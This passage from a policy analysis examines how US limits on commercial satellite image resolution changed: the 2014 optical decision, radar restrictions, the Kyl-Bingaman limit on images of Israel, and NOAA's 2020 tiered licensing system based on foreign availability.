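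Officials could still reasonably have acted on a forecast, as the Clinton administration had done when it licensed 1 m satellites in 1994. The Senate committee's forecast for half a metre was good, since Japan launched a satellite at that resolution five months after the decision. Foreign companies took much longer to approach the resolution that the United States actually allowed. Airbus' *Pléiades Neo* satellites, which offer 30 cm images, entered service only in 2021. Expected competition can therefore explain why the government lowered the limit below 0.5 m in 2014, but it is a weaker explanation for going as far as 0.25 m.

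The expected competition also depended partly on what other governments would permit. France and the United States, the two countries with the most active industries, both had half-metre limits on open sales. In September 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which builds French satellite cameras, was asking Paris to relax its limit, and DigitalGlobe was asking the same of Washington. A Dutch military intelligence officer told SpaceNews that he hoped the limit would be broken somewhere, and that if others offered sharper images, "I don't think the U.S. will stay behind for long". Edward McGaffigan had argued in the 1990s for an agreement among suppliers in roughly this position, but France and the United States had no agreement that obliged either to keep its limit.

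### Aircraft, senators and the government as customer

DigitalGlobe complained more about aerial photography than about foreign satellites. Its chief executive said in 2013 that companies with aircraft already sold 0.3 m images of most of the globe, and an Italian executive said the best urban images had a resolution of 7 cm. Google's mapping specialist called 0.3 m Google's "sweet spot". The limit stopped satellite operators from selling images that the public could already get from aerial photography.

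The comparison with aircraft is weaker as a security argument. Satellites, unlike aircraft, can pass over a country without permission. A government would worry about satellite images of a closed military base, and aerial photographs of Denver or Milan are no substitute for those. SpaceNews noted that this reasoning had long supported the half-metre limit, although nobody at the conference where the executives spoke defended it. Aerial competition therefore better explains why the company wanted the change than why the security agencies accepted it.

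DigitalGlobe had influential supporters. Roll Call's *Commerce Satellite Decision Big Win for Udall* (2014) quotes USA Today's description of Mark Udall, a senator from Colorado, as the company's "most significant congressional advocate". Colorado's other senator, Michael Bennet, had written a bill that led to looser export rules for satellites and their parts, which the government published in final form a month before the DigitalGlobe decision. Customers also supported the change, including the head of a mapping-software company, who wrote an opinion article in favour. Scott said he knew of no significant opposition in the United States, and the privacy groups that Marks telephoned had taken no position against the change. Lobbying probably helped to bring the request to the White House, but it is less likely to explain the intelligence agencies' support, because they had their own reasons.

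The agencies were DigitalGlobe's main customers, and their budgets were shrinking. In the last quarter of 2014, the US government supplied $114.4 million of the company's $185.7 million in revenue, or 62%, according to DigitalGlobe (2015). The journalist Colin Clark reported that Clapper expected a substantial part of the coming intelligence cuts to fall on commercial images. If the government bought less, other customers would have to pay more of the cost of keeping the satellites in orbit, and sharper images could attract them.

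Officials mentioned other advantages. Betty Sapp, director of the National Reconnaissance Office, told a conference in April 2014 that her agency wanted to use its own satellites differently from commercial ones, and that the finer resolution "helps us a lot". Admiral William McRaven, the commander of American special operations forces, said that he could show allies commercial images when secret ones were hard to share. Defense Media Network's *Intelligence Agencies, USSOCOM Signal Support for Higher Resolution Commercial Satellite Imagery* reports both speeches. A year later John Charles, an NGA official, told Trajectory Magazine's *Dark Skies, Bright Future* that the agencies had considered the security risks and decided that "the pros outweigh the cons". He said that looser limits let companies compete, take risks and develop capabilities that the agencies could then use.

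The government's interest as a customer is probably the best-supported explanation. The officials with the most reason to defend the limit recommended ending it, and their public comments were mainly about what they would gain. Foreign competition mattered partly for the same reason, since a company that lost foreign customers would be a weaker supplier to the NGA. This ranking is an inference, because the White House did not publish its reasons.

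Sharper images did not bring in new customers at once. DigitalGlobe's revenue outside the US government fell by 1.8% in the last quarter of 2014, when it could already sell at 0.41 m but not yet at 0.31 m. The company was still confident. It had been keeping another satellite, GeoEye-2, in storage until demand justified a launch, and seven weeks after the approval it decided to launch the satellite and renamed it WorldView-4.

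### The radar limit outlives its match

American policy was stricter for radar, which works at night and through cloud, than for cameras. It was especially strict about raw radar signal data, from which specialists can extract more than a picture. When Kessler wrote, images from Canadian, German and Italian radar satellites were on sale, but no American company operated a commercial radar satellite. Many people in the industry told Kessler that the stricter policy was one reason none had tried.

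On 8 October 2013 the European company Astrium announced that its TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X radar satellites could produce 0.25 m images. The images covered small areas and, according to NOAA's 2022 list, reached that resolution in only one direction. Even so, by 2013 the case that a foreign seller had beaten the American half-metre limit was stronger for radar than for photographs.

The radar limit stayed, and in 2017 Vedda described American regulation of radar images as an "insurmountable barrier to entry". NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) confirms that licences still forbade radar images finer than 0.5 m, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 m. Both figures measure impulse response, the width of the smear that a single bright point leaves in a radar image. If the 0.24 m figure held both along and across the image, foreign customers were getting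 more than four times as much detail per square metre as American licences allowed. NOAA moved to a system based on foreign availability in 2020 and lifted remaining radar conditions in 2023.

Foreign supply alone did not settle either case. The optical limit was dropped despite relatively weak foreign competition, while the radar limit lasted for a long time even though competition was stronger. DigitalGlobe had a nearly finished optical satellite, a large government contract and a senator's support, whereas American radar had no company of that size. A strict limit keeps out the firms that would later lobby against it and supply the agencies that might speak up for them. Security officials may also have thought radar more dangerous, since it works through the cloud and darkness that can hide a country from a camera.

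The Commerce Department used the radar example in 2020 to argue that waiting for foreign competitors was a mistake even when the government responded promptly. Under such a system, it wrote, American industry was "guaranteed to be no better than tied for first place". If the department had allowed American companies to sell at 0.24 m as soon as foreign companies did, the Americans could have matched their rivals but not beaten them. A foreign company could then have offered 0.20 m, knowing that American companies could not follow until the rules changed again.

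The argument holds for a limit that always follows the best foreign product. American limits on photographs had not worked that way, since officials had repeatedly let companies stay ahead of foreign sellers, most recently in 2014. A company can also outsell rivals that offer the same resolution, because customers compare price, speed of delivery and how often a satellite passes over the same place.

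The argument is also mainly commercial. Restricting detailed images helps a government keep them from adversaries as long as no other country can supply them. The Commerce Department conceded that restrictions had largely protected national security in the early years, because American companies were often the only source. A limit that closely tracks what foreign suppliers offer preserves that benefit until it disappears, but it prevents domestic companies from taking the lead.

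### Did the limits create the competitors?

Some critics even blame the restrictions for the foreign satellites. Vedda writes that they appeared partly "because of (not in spite of)" strict American export controls, which prompted other countries to invest in their own technology. The Commerce Department said in 2020 that regulation had "arguably" led some operators to set up abroad. Executives told Kessler much the same around 2008, and several of them spoke of creating our own competitors.

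Much of this evidence concerns the control on satellite parts, not the limit on image sharpness. Since 1999 American law had treated almost every satellite part as a munition, and exporting one required State Department approval. Kessler's interviewees explained how this could build up a rival. A European satellite manufacturer that wanted an American component faced delay and might be refused, so it bought a slightly worse one elsewhere, and its order paid for the other supplier to improve. A limit on image sharpness, by contrast, could create a competitor only if customers who wanted sharper images than American companies were allowed to sell paid for a new satellite instead.

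For cameras, the resolutions make that unlikely. The foreign satellites in orbit by June 2014 had resolutions of 0.7 m or coarser, while American companies were free to sell half-metre images to almost anyone. A government that built a 0.7 m satellite was not doing so to get detail that the United States withheld, because it could have bought sharper images from an American company.

Such governments wanted control. Kessler's survey of twelve countries describes a series of state programmes built for national reconnaissance, with commercial sales as a by-product. Kessler's interviewees acknowledged that foreign governments considered owning and operating such satellites necessary for their security. France was selling SPOT images before any private American company had a high-resolution satellite that the US government could restrict. Canada's space agency paid 80% of the cost of the radar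 satellite RadarSat-1, and NASA launched it in exchange for images, so the United States directly helped to create that competitor.

France is awkward for the critics in another way. According to Kessler, its policies on high-resolution satellites were very similar to those of the United States, and unlike many of its neighbours it also treated most satellite parts as munitions. It still became the leading foreign supplier of photographs. Public money seems to have mattered more than these policies. Most foreign operators' satellites were built with substantial government funding, whereas the US government expected American companies to compete without subsidies, although it was a very large customer.

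The sale of two French satellites to the United Arab Emirates in July 2013 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Lockheed Martin lost the contract, worth about €700 million, and Scott cited the loss as a sign of growing foreign strength. Clark found it unclear whether American resolution limits had played any part, and reported that the French had also offered training and software. American controls applied to the French satellites too. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, stated in a question to the government that they contained components designed in the United States whose export American law prohibited.

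Shutter control may have done more than the resolution limit to send customers elsewhere. American companies told Kessler that clients expected the United States to cut off images without warning. Other governments reviewed sensitive sales case by case, which was less predictable on paper, but customers regarded them as less restrictive. A buyer who expected a cutoff would want its own satellite or a second supplier, however sharp the American images were.

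Evidence that companies moved abroad is thin. The Commerce Department named none in 2020. It reported issuing about 25 licences between 1992 and 2006 and well over 100 in the next 14 years. Strict conditions therefore did not stop companies from applying, though the figures don't count those that never applied. Kessler promised the executives confidentiality, so readers cannot check their examples. The executives also had an interest in looser rules.

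The claim is strongest for radar, where the limit was coarser than what foreign companies sold and American firms stayed out for years. But governments in Canada, Germany and Italy had paid for much or all of their countries' first commercial radar satellites, because they used the images themselves or wanted a national industry. The American limit probably did not lead to those satellites, though it did spare their operators, and the private companies that followed, from American competition.

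## What happened when a limit was tied by law to foreign supply?

Under the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, American satellite companies may sell images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those sold by foreign companies. The limit stayed at 2 m for about eight years after a foreign company offered sharper images, although under the law it should have loosened soon afterward.

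### The law and its test

The amendment followed several years of argument over who could photograph Israel from space. Zerbini and Fradley's *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* traces the argument to 1992, when the United Arab Emirates tried to buy an imaging satellite from an American firm. The State Department refused, reportedly after Israeli pressure. The dispute over Eyeglass's planned ground station in Saudi Arabia ended in May 1995, when the company promised not to photograph Israel. That year President Clinton ordered the release of more than 860,000 old spy-satellite pictures. One of them, a 1971 view of the Dimona nuclear reactor, appeared on the front page of Israel's most-read newspaper on 25 June 1996. Senator Jon Kyl introduced the amendment the next day, with support from Senator Jeff Bingaman, whom Edward McGaffigan advised.

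The law forbids federal agencies from licensing images of Israel unless they are "no more detailed or precise than" those available from commercial sources. The same test applies to the release of spy pictures. Congress did not specify a resolution or say which commercial sources count. NOAA counts only foreign sellers, because the law itself determines what American companies may sell and counting them would have been circular. In 2006 it promised to monitor what resolution was "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities from non-U.S. sources".

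NOAA put no numbers on these words, but its later decisions show roughly what it means by them. It counts a foreign satellite's sharp pictures of Israel only if someone is selling them. It has also counted it against a seller if customers must apply for the images or may not pass them on. It disregards satellites whose home governments limit the resolution of images on sale. Read literally, that rule would exclude a French satellite under a half-metre limit, even though half a metre is far sharper than 2 m. NOAA has not said whether it applied the rule this way.

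The law covers both taking and selling images, but NOAA restricts only their release, according to the minutes of its advisory committee on commercial remote sensing (ACCRES 2017). Companies can therefore photograph Israel at full sharpness, then degrade the images they sell. The limit covers radar as well as cameras, and in practice it extends to the Palestinian territories and the Golan Heights, which the law does not mention.

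### How one metre became two

NOAA first set the limit at 1 m. Zerbini and Fradley recount that in November 1996 officials reasoned that Russia's 2 m film images were as good as 1 m digital images. In July 1998 the State and Commerce departments found that 1 m images were not readily and reliably available, and the limit became 2 m. In a trade report, *US Halts Satellite Images of Israel*, a State Department spokesman presented the ban as an effort to relieve Israeli fears that detailed images might reach enemies. The decision was formally a finding about the market, but foreign policy evidently mattered too.

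The stricter 2 m limit for Israel took effect before the first American 1 m satellite flew. Space Imaging could then sell IKONOS images of almost everywhere else at 0.82 m. A 2 m image of Israel had about a sixth as many pixels for the same area.

### Two reviews with opposite results

NOAA also promised in its 2006 rule to review foreign supply at least once a year and publish the findings. Zerbini and Fradley found no published findings when they looked, only a brief mention of a 2007 review that had changed nothing. The next known review was under way by August 2017, when NOAA told ACCRES that two American licensees had supplied evidence of sharper foreign images.

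NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018) kept the limit at 2 m. NOAA accepted that foreign companies were photographing Israel at finer resolution but found that very little of this imagery was for sale. Customers had to apply for it, and the terms of sale often stopped them from sharing it. NOAA did not publish its method or name the sellers it had considered.

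Less than two years later, NOAA reached the opposite conclusion and gave much more detail. Brothers (2020) presented the study to the advisory committee on 25 June 2020 in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*. The study found 12 commercial operators in 8 foreign countries that sold images from sensors with a resolution finer than 2 m. Another 13 countries ran satellites with such resolutions for both civilian and military use, and about half of these offered data commercially. More than 20 further satellites or constellations were planned or awaiting launch.

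None of this proved that anyone sold sharp images of Israel, so NOAA asked. It contacted 16 operators and resellers:

| Answer | Number of sellers |
|---|---|
| Sold images of Israel finer than 2 m | 5 |
| Did not sell them | 7 |
| Unclear answer or no response | 4 |

NOAA also obtained 12 sample images and had the resolution of each measured twice, independently. Three were black-and-white, three were multispectral and six were pansharpened, which means software had combined a sharp black-and-white image with a coarser colour one. Their resolutions ranged from 4 m to 0.4 m and differed from the advertised figures by 5.8 cm on average and 9.8 cm at most. The sellers supplied the samples free, according to SpaceNews, so NOAA did not test whether an ordinary customer could buy them.

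NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery*, published on 21 July 2020, changed the limit from 2 m to 0.4 m. The number of pixels covering a given area rose by a factor of

(2.0 ÷ 0.4)² = 25

so a truck 5 m long and 2 m wide went from 2.5 pixels to about 62. The new figure also applied to archived images, which let companies sell sharper versions of pictures they had earlier degraded.

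Fewer than half of the sellers that gave a clear answer sold sharp images of Israel, yet NOAA now considered such images readily and consistently available. That is a reasonable reading of the phrase, since a customer needs only one or two willing sellers, but it is loose enough that officials could have defended either result on similar evidence. Brothers told the committee that markets had opened up since 2018, often through resellers. *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza*, published by EAMENA, the archaeology project for which Zerbini and Fradley worked, disputes this because the main foreign satellites had been in orbit since 2015 or earlier. Both may be partly right, since satellites can be in orbit for years before their images are easy to buy.

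If NOAA's best sample came from South Korea's KOMPSAT-3A, American images at the new limit could be more detailed than the foreign ones they were supposed to match. University of Oxford's *Oxford archaeologists win access to restricted satellite images of Israel* identifies KOMPSAT-3A as a satellite that reached 0.4 m, but the satellite does so only by oversampling images recorded at about 0.55 m. An American company that degrades a 0.3 m image to 0.4 m sells detail its camera recorded, with about 1.9 times as many recorded pixels per area as KOMPSAT-3A provides.

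### Eight years late

In 2012, the European company now called Airbus made the earliest documented foreign sales of images of Israel finer than 2 m. Its first Pléiades satellite had reached orbit in December 2011. The satellite's camera recorded black-and-white images at 0.7 m, which the company resampled to 0.5 m.

| Foreign satellite | Resolution offered | Available from | American limit reached 0.4 m | Lag |
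|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pléiades | 0.5 m | 2012 | July 2020 | About 8 years |
| KOMPSAT-3A | 0.4 m | After launch in March 2015 | July 2020 | Up to 5 years 4 months |

The 2 m figure was probably out of date for at least eight years. A Russian-American venture was already selling Russian images at about 1.5 m resolution in 1999, and an Israeli-American one had a satellite with 1.8 m resolution from 2000. Zerbini and Fradley report no sales of images of Israel before those by Airbus, but if either venture sold such images, the figure was out of date almost from the start.

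NOAA's requirement of "sufficient quantities" might excuse part of the delay, but only for the finest images. When Zerbini and Fradley mapped the available images, the KOMPSAT-3A archive covered just 6% of Israel and 16% of the Palestinian territories, so a cautious regulator could have doubted that 0.4 m images were plentiful enough. But Pléiades had covered all of both areas at 0.5 m. On that evidence, NOAA could have moved to 0.5 m years earlier without waiting for KOMPSAT-3A.

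### American resellers were never covered

The law restricts what the government may license, and American companies need no licence to resell images from foreign satellites. An American customer could therefore buy a half-metre French image of Israel from an American dealer while DigitalGlobe could sell its own images of the country only at 2 m. Brothers confirmed in 2020 that domestic resellers could do this "without restriction".

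Many dealers did not know the rule. In early 2017, Zerbini and Fradley asked an American retailer for Pléiades images of the Palestinian territories. The retailer first refused, then agreed after unspecified checks. A second retailer insisted it could not sell them Pléiades images finer than 2 m, but offered them sharper KOMPSAT-3A images of the same area.

Google Earth was inconsistent too. It showed sharp Airbus imagery of about 175 km² of the West Bank but blurred most of the Israeli territory in the same imagery. Near the Lebanese border, it left a strip of Israel about 1.5 km wide unblurred. Zerbini and Fradley suggest that this inconsistency may have been quiet resistance to the limit. Careless editing is at least as likely an explanation for the strip, but it would not explain why the West Bank was left sharp.

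### Why the limit was so slow to change

NOAA appears to have conducted no reviews from 2012 to 2017, about five of the eight years. The 2018 review then took at least 14 months and kept the old figure, which NOAA changed 21 months later. The lack of reviews therefore explains more of the delay than the disputed 2018 decision does.

NOAA had promised annual reviews but faced no penalty for missing them. Zerbini and Fradley point out that NOAA was short of money and staff while the number of satellites was growing fast. They also argue that American operators had little to gain from raising the subject and risked annoying the government. DigitalGlobe had campaigned hard to loosen the general half-metre limit, but images of one small country were worth much less. Even so, two licensees eventually supplied evidence.

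The 2018 result is harder to explain, because researchers had bought such images from American dealers. According to EAMENA, NOAA had anonymously asked American retailers what they could sell. Retailers who wrongly believed that the limit applied to them would have answered that nothing finer than 2 m was available, and NOAA would have taken the effect of its own limit as evidence for keeping it. This would fit what happened to Zerbini and Fradley, but EAMENA heard it second-hand and NOAA has published nothing to confirm it. The Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka suspected political pressure but acknowledged in *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel* that one can only speculate about NOAA's reasons.

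Zerbini and Fradley contributed mainly by assembling the evidence in public. Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, says the basic research took two weeks in March 2017. They wrote to NOAA that month and got no reply. NOAA credited the licensees, not the archaeologists, with prompting the first review. Their paper appeared in *Space Policy* in early 2018, some months before NOAA rejected its conclusion.

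Fradley and Zerbini probably had more influence on the second review. Mimi Kirk of Al-Shabaka raised the matter at the advisory committee's meeting in June 2019, where officials acknowledged there would be another review in 2020. Fradley was then put in touch with Brothers, who followed up some of the paper's points. NOAA adopted the figure the paper had identified as the best on the market but never publicly mentioned the research. Zerbini had died in July 2019, before the review took place.

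### What the limit cost, and what it protected

EAMENA records archaeological sites across the Middle East and North Africa, mostly from free images on services such as Google Earth. In 2 m images of the Palestinian territories, its staff could see new buildings and spreading farmland, but not looters' pits, small encroachments on sites, or most of the sites themselves. In Jordan and Tunisia, the project could use images at about 0.5 m.

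Human-rights researchers had similar trouble. Al-Shabaka's *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception* argues that blurred images made it much harder to measure the damage from Israel's military operations in Gaza in 2008–09, 2012 and 2014. Hagit Ofran of Peace Now, an Israeli group that opposes settlements, said that at the old resolution it was hard to tell "a new house" from "a chicken coop", according to Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel*. Organisations with money could get round the limit. UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite analysis service, used Pléiades images to assess the damage in Gaza in 2014. The limit mainly affected people who relied on free maps or needed American images from before 2012, when the Pléiades archive began.

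Israel objected that Hezbollah and Hamas could use sharp commercial images to plan rocket strikes on military and civilian sites. Amnon Harari, who ran the defence ministry's space programmes, said in 2020 that it was "always preferable to be seen blurred, rather than precisely". That was a sound reason for a limit while American companies were the only practical source, but from 2012 on, anyone with money and a willing seller could get the images elsewhere. By 2023 Hamas had other options, including imaging satellites launched by Iran, according to NPR's *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country*. The limit may still have denied free, convenient images to groups with fewer resources, but it also denied them to archaeologists.

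### The limit in 2026

NOAA seems to have published no new figure since July 2020, so the limit apparently still stands at 0.4 m in late 2026. NOAA lifted the other resolution limits in August 2023 but kept this one, according to Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*. The limit is separate from the recent American pressure on companies to withhold images of Middle Eastern war zones, which Abdel-Ghani (2026) describes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*.

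Some companies apply the limit more widely than they must. Joe Morrison of Umbra, an American radar company, told Payload that if a corner of an image of Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt included Israel, Umbra treated the whole image as restricted because it saw "no upside" in testing the rule. Free maps have also been slow to improve. EAMENA counted only four sharp images of Gaza City added to Google Earth Pro in about three years after the change.

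The 0.4 m limit may already be out of date again. EAMENA says that Airbus' Pléiades Neo satellites have photographed Israel at 0.3 m since 2021 and that NOAA has been unwilling to reopen the question. But in October 2023 Morrison still spoke of a foreign company publishing such images of Israel as only a possibility, and said American companies could ask NOAA for a change if it happened. NOAA's test is whether customers can readily buy the images. If they can, the limit has lagged behind foreign supply for up to five years, though this lag matters less than the last one. An image at 0.3 m has about 1.8 times as many pixels as one at 0.4 m, whereas the first Pléiades images had 16 times as many as those American companies could sell.

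## What replaced fixed resolution limits in 2020?

Since July 2020, the United States has compared each new American imaging satellite with what customers can already buy. A satellite that offers nothing new gets a licence with few restrictions. One that offers something new may face limits, but these expire within three years unless a cabinet secretary asks for more time. The Commerce Department adopted this system only after the industry objected to its first draft, which used fixed numbers.

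### The draft of 2019

President Trump ordered the department to review its satellite rules in May 2018, and NOAA, which issues the licences, published draft rules a year later. The draft sorted satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Applicants with low-risk satellites would get an answer within 60 days, light conditions and an exemption from shutter control. Those with high-risk satellites would wait up to 90 days and face heavier conditions, including restrictions on radar, night-time and infrared images.

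NOAA separated the two groups with a list of technical criteria, and a satellite generally had to meet all of them to count as low-risk. Its black-and-white images could be no finer than 15 m and its colour images no finer than 30 m. These figures came from the government's Landsat programme, whose images are public. Another criterion was whether the satellite could photograph the same spot more than once in 24 hours. NOAA promised to review the list at least every two years and to make any changes through public rulemaking.

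A 15 m limit was very coarse for 2019. France had been selling 10 m images since 1986, and a truck 5 m long and 2 m wide fills only about 4% of a 15 m pixel. The limit was set at a level that was certainly harmless rather than at the point where harm might begin. NOAA estimated that about 40% of existing licensees would have counted as low-risk, most of them educational institutions.

NOAA received 27 comments on the draft. Companies liked that it published many licence conditions that only the government and existing licensees had seen before, but they objected that nearly every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. To commenters, even the softened conditions looked permanent once written into a regulation, and they doubted that NOAA could update its criteria as fast as the technology changed. Many thought the draft was so rigid that it would set the industry back, perhaps by decades.

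### Why the department rejected adjustable numbers

Some commenters suggested keeping the draft but setting less cautious thresholds. NOAA rejected this in its final rule of 20 May 2020 because the thresholds would have needed regular changes to keep up with foreign competition, imaging technology and new ways of reducing the risks, and each change would have required another rulemaking. The department's record supports this concern, since it had last updated the rules in 2006 and the new revision took two years from Trump's order.

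The other reason was foreign supply. Restricting an American satellite doesn't prevent harm if a foreign company sells the same images, so even a well-chosen threshold based on risk can fail. NOAA estimated that more than 250 foreign systems had started operating or been planned since 2006, and that more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites.

The department instead took up a proposal from several commenters and its advisory committee, ACCRES, to ask whether comparable data was already available, and from whom. An American restriction could still work if only American companies sold the data, but it would achieve little if foreign companies sold it, however sensitive the data was.

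President Clinton's 1994 directive had also favoured satellites that matched the world market, but it let officials impose any conditions they thought security required. The 2020 rule bars them from adding to the conditions it lists. It is narrower in one respect, because it counts only data that a customer can obtain now, while Clinton's presumption also covered images that foreign companies planned to sell.

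### From application to licence

The rule took effect on 20 July 2020. Its current text, as NOAA administers it, sets out these steps:

1. The applicant describes the satellite on a standard form and may attach evidence that others already sell similar data. NOAA has seven days to decide whether the application is complete.
2. Within another seven days, NOAA compares the satellite's data with what is on the market and assigns the satellite to a tier.
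3. The Defense or State Department may contest the tier, but only an official at the level of assistant secretary or above can do so.
4. If the satellite is in Tier 3, the two departments have 21 days to propose temporary conditions.
5. NOAA grants or refuses the licence within 60 days of declaring the application complete. It must presume that the applicant will obey the law unless it has specific, credible evidence to the contrary, and it cannot refuse a licence because a satellite is too capable.

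The comparison in the second step covers "unenhanced data", meaning a satellite's raw or lightly corrected output. Sharper images made by combining satellite data with other sources do not count. Data is "available" if non-government buyers can readily and consistently obtain it. Two sets of data are "substantially the same" if one is a market substitute for the other. NOAA weighs resolution, spectral bands, how often the satellite returns, the time of day it takes images and any foreign government restrictions. It judges a satellite by its best performance, so an operator whose camera can take 1 m images cannot get easier treatment by promising to collect only 5 m images.

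| Tier | Who already supplies comparable data | Conditions in the licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers that NOAA does not license, such as foreign companies | Nine standard conditions, mostly ones the law requires, including the limit on images of Israel |
| 2 | Only NOAA's own licensees | The same nine, plus shutter control and a restriction on photographing objects in orbit |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus any temporary conditions |

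The restriction on photographing objects in orbit protects secret satellites, among others. A company must get written consent from another satellite's owner, and give NOAA five days' notice, before taking a picture in which that satellite covers at least 3 × 3 pixels.

Apart from the limit on Israel, only Tier 3 licences can contain a resolution limit of the old kind. The Defense or State Department proposes the condition and NOAA reviews it. NOAA must consider whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would work, and whether the government or the company could deal with the risk another way. The condition may cover only data that nobody else offers. The test is less demanding than it looks, because NOAA must accept the two departments' own findings on these points as final. If NOAA still objects, it must take the dispute to an interagency committee.

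A temporary condition lasts up to a year from when the government first obtains data good enough to evaluate what the satellite can do. NOAA can extend the condition twice, by a year each time, if the department requesting the extension shows that the reasons for the condition still hold. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can request an extension, and neither may delegate the task. The government is supposed to use the time to adapt its operations to the new kind of image.

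A satellite's tier can change after it gets its licence. In NOAA's example, an American satellite that takes 10 m shortwave infrared images is in Tier 2 as long as only American companies sell such images. Once a foreign company sells similar ones, NOAA moves the satellite to Tier 1 and its operator no longer has to obey shutter control orders. Tier 3 satellites move to Tier 2 when their temporary conditions expire and their data goes on sale. A satellite can return to a stricter tier only if its owner requests a change to the licence, for instance to add a better sensor, and the owner can withdraw the request after learning that it would have this effect.

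### One radar satellite under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company wanted to launch a radar satellite with a resolution of 0.25 m in one direction and 0.10 m in the other. Under the 2006 rules, it would have waited up to 120 days, or longer if the government needed more time for its review. It would then have received conditions it could not have known in advance, including the 0.5 m limit on radar images and restrictions on where the satellite could send its data. Under the 2019 draft, the radar would have made the satellite high-risk, but the company could have read the conditions before applying.

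Under the final rule, NOAA has to decide whether anyone sells comparable radar data. It used to compare radars by the size of a square pixel on the ground. By late 2022, NOAA had switched to bits per square metre, a measure that also takes noise into account:

information density = bandwidth per square metre of ground × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

NOAA treats two radars as comparable if their results are within 25% of each other. The bandwidth term is roughly one divided by the product of the two resolutions, or 1 ÷ (0.25 × 0.10) = 40 for the imaginary satellite. If the signal is seven times as strong as the noise, the logarithm is 3, and the satellite achieves about 40 × 3 = 120 bits per square metre.

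In late 2022, the best foreign radar on NOAA's list was Italy's second-generation COSMO-SkyMed, at 59 bits per square metre. The imaginary satellite has twice that density, so it isn't in Tier 1. Other American companies had licences for even better radars, but if temporary conditions kept them from selling their best data, that data was not "available" either. The satellite would then go into Tier 3, and the Defense Department could ask for a limit on its sales.

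By mid-2023 the result would have been different. The Finnish company ICEYE advertised a new product that improved resolution in one direction from 0.25 m to 0.05 m, and NOAA raised ICEYE's rating from 23 to 115 bits per square metre based on a company brochure. The imaginary satellite is within 25% of that figure. If it also resembled ICEYE's satellites in other respects, such as how often they return to the same place, NOAA could have moved it to Tier 1 and dropped both the temporary conditions and shutter control without any change to the regulations.

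### What the benchmark tables show

NOAA publishes the figures it uses as a starting point for these comparisons. It promises to update them at least quarterly and invites anyone to send evidence of data on sale, according to *Tier Categorization* from the Office of Space Commerce, which has included NOAA's licensing staff since November 2022. The table lists some entries for late 2022.

| Type of image | Best available foreign data | Best American system |
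|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white | 0.30 m (France) | 0.25 m |
| Multispectral | 0.7 m (Argentina) | 0.62 m |
| Video | 0.9 m (China) | 0.5 m |
| Hyperspectral | 10 m (China) | 24 m (shared with Germany) |
| Shortwave infrared | 20 m (European Space Agency) | 3.7 m |
| X-band radar | 59 bits/m² (Italy) | 1,619 bits/m² |

The American figures are the best performance that licences allowed, so actual performance may have been lower. Even so, the American lead clearly varied by type of image. It was small in black-and-white photographs, and China had the finer resolution in hyperspectral images. In radar, the best American licence allowed about 27 times the information density of the best foreign product.

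When NOAA published these figures, it had 71 licences in Tier 1, none in Tier 2 and 19 in Tier 3. By mid-2023 the numbers were 74, 1 and 22. About 79% of licences were therefore in the least restricted tier in late 2022, so shutter control orders could apply to only about a fifth of American licences. By contrast, the 2019 draft would have put only about 40% of licensees in its low-risk group.

It is odd that Tier 2 is empty, because in 2020 officials informally mentioned "maximize the number of 'Tier 2' licenses" as a measure of success, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024). A Tier 2 satellite produces data that no foreign company can offer, and the government can still order its operator to stop in an emergency. Temporary conditions may explain the lack of Tier 2 licences. While a condition keeps a new kind of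 data off the market, that data does not count as available, so every American satellite that could produce it remains in Tier 3.

### The expiry of July 2023

When NOAA published the rule, it expected a typical radar applicant to land in Tier 1 or Tier 2, with no lasting restrictions on its radar. But according to Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* (2023), the Defense Department worried that sharp radar images would reveal secrets about military bases to foreign governments, so it insisted on Tier 3 conditions for the leading companies, capping the resolution they could sell to anyone but the US government.

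Umbra, a radar company, could not sell other customers the underlying data for any image finer than 25 cm. Radar resolution varies with the viewing angle, so Umbra sometimes collected data that was slightly too sharp and had to store it separately. Its satellites could reach about 16 cm, which gives about 2.4 times as many pixels as 25 cm for the same area.

The 25 cm limit was twice as fine as the old 0.5 m one, but it nearly matched the 0.24 m that foreign companies already sold in 2020. NOAA had criticised limits that merely follow foreign competitors, yet the new system held Umbra to such a limit for its first three years. This was partly by design, because a temporary condition may restrict only data that nobody else offers, so the limit depends on the finest resolution foreign companies sell.

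The first temporary conditions reached their three-year limit on 19 July 2023. NOAA removed 39 of them from its Tier 3 licences, including all those on X-band radar, the type that Umbra and ICEYE use. It also narrowed geographic restrictions on certain kinds of imaging to less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and dropped some limits on photographing objects in space and on returning quickly to the same target. Umbra published images at 16 cm resolution on 7 August, the day NOAA announced the changes.

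The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023) quotes NOAA's administrator, Rick Spinrad, as saying that the agency had kept its promise to lift the restrictions within three years, but adds that a small number of conditions stayed at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who has to justify them again each year. NOAA did not say what those conditions restricted.

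The conditions ended when they did mainly because the rule had set a deadline and, for most of them, the Secretary of Defense did not ask for more time. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense that this showed "a healthy process" for adapting to foreign competition, but competition does not explain the timing well. ICEYE's new product, which had appeared shortly before, offered 115 bits per square metre, about a fourteenth of what the best American licence had allowed in late 2022. Had NOAA waited for foreign companies to match American radar, many of the conditions could have stayed.

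### The rule since 2023

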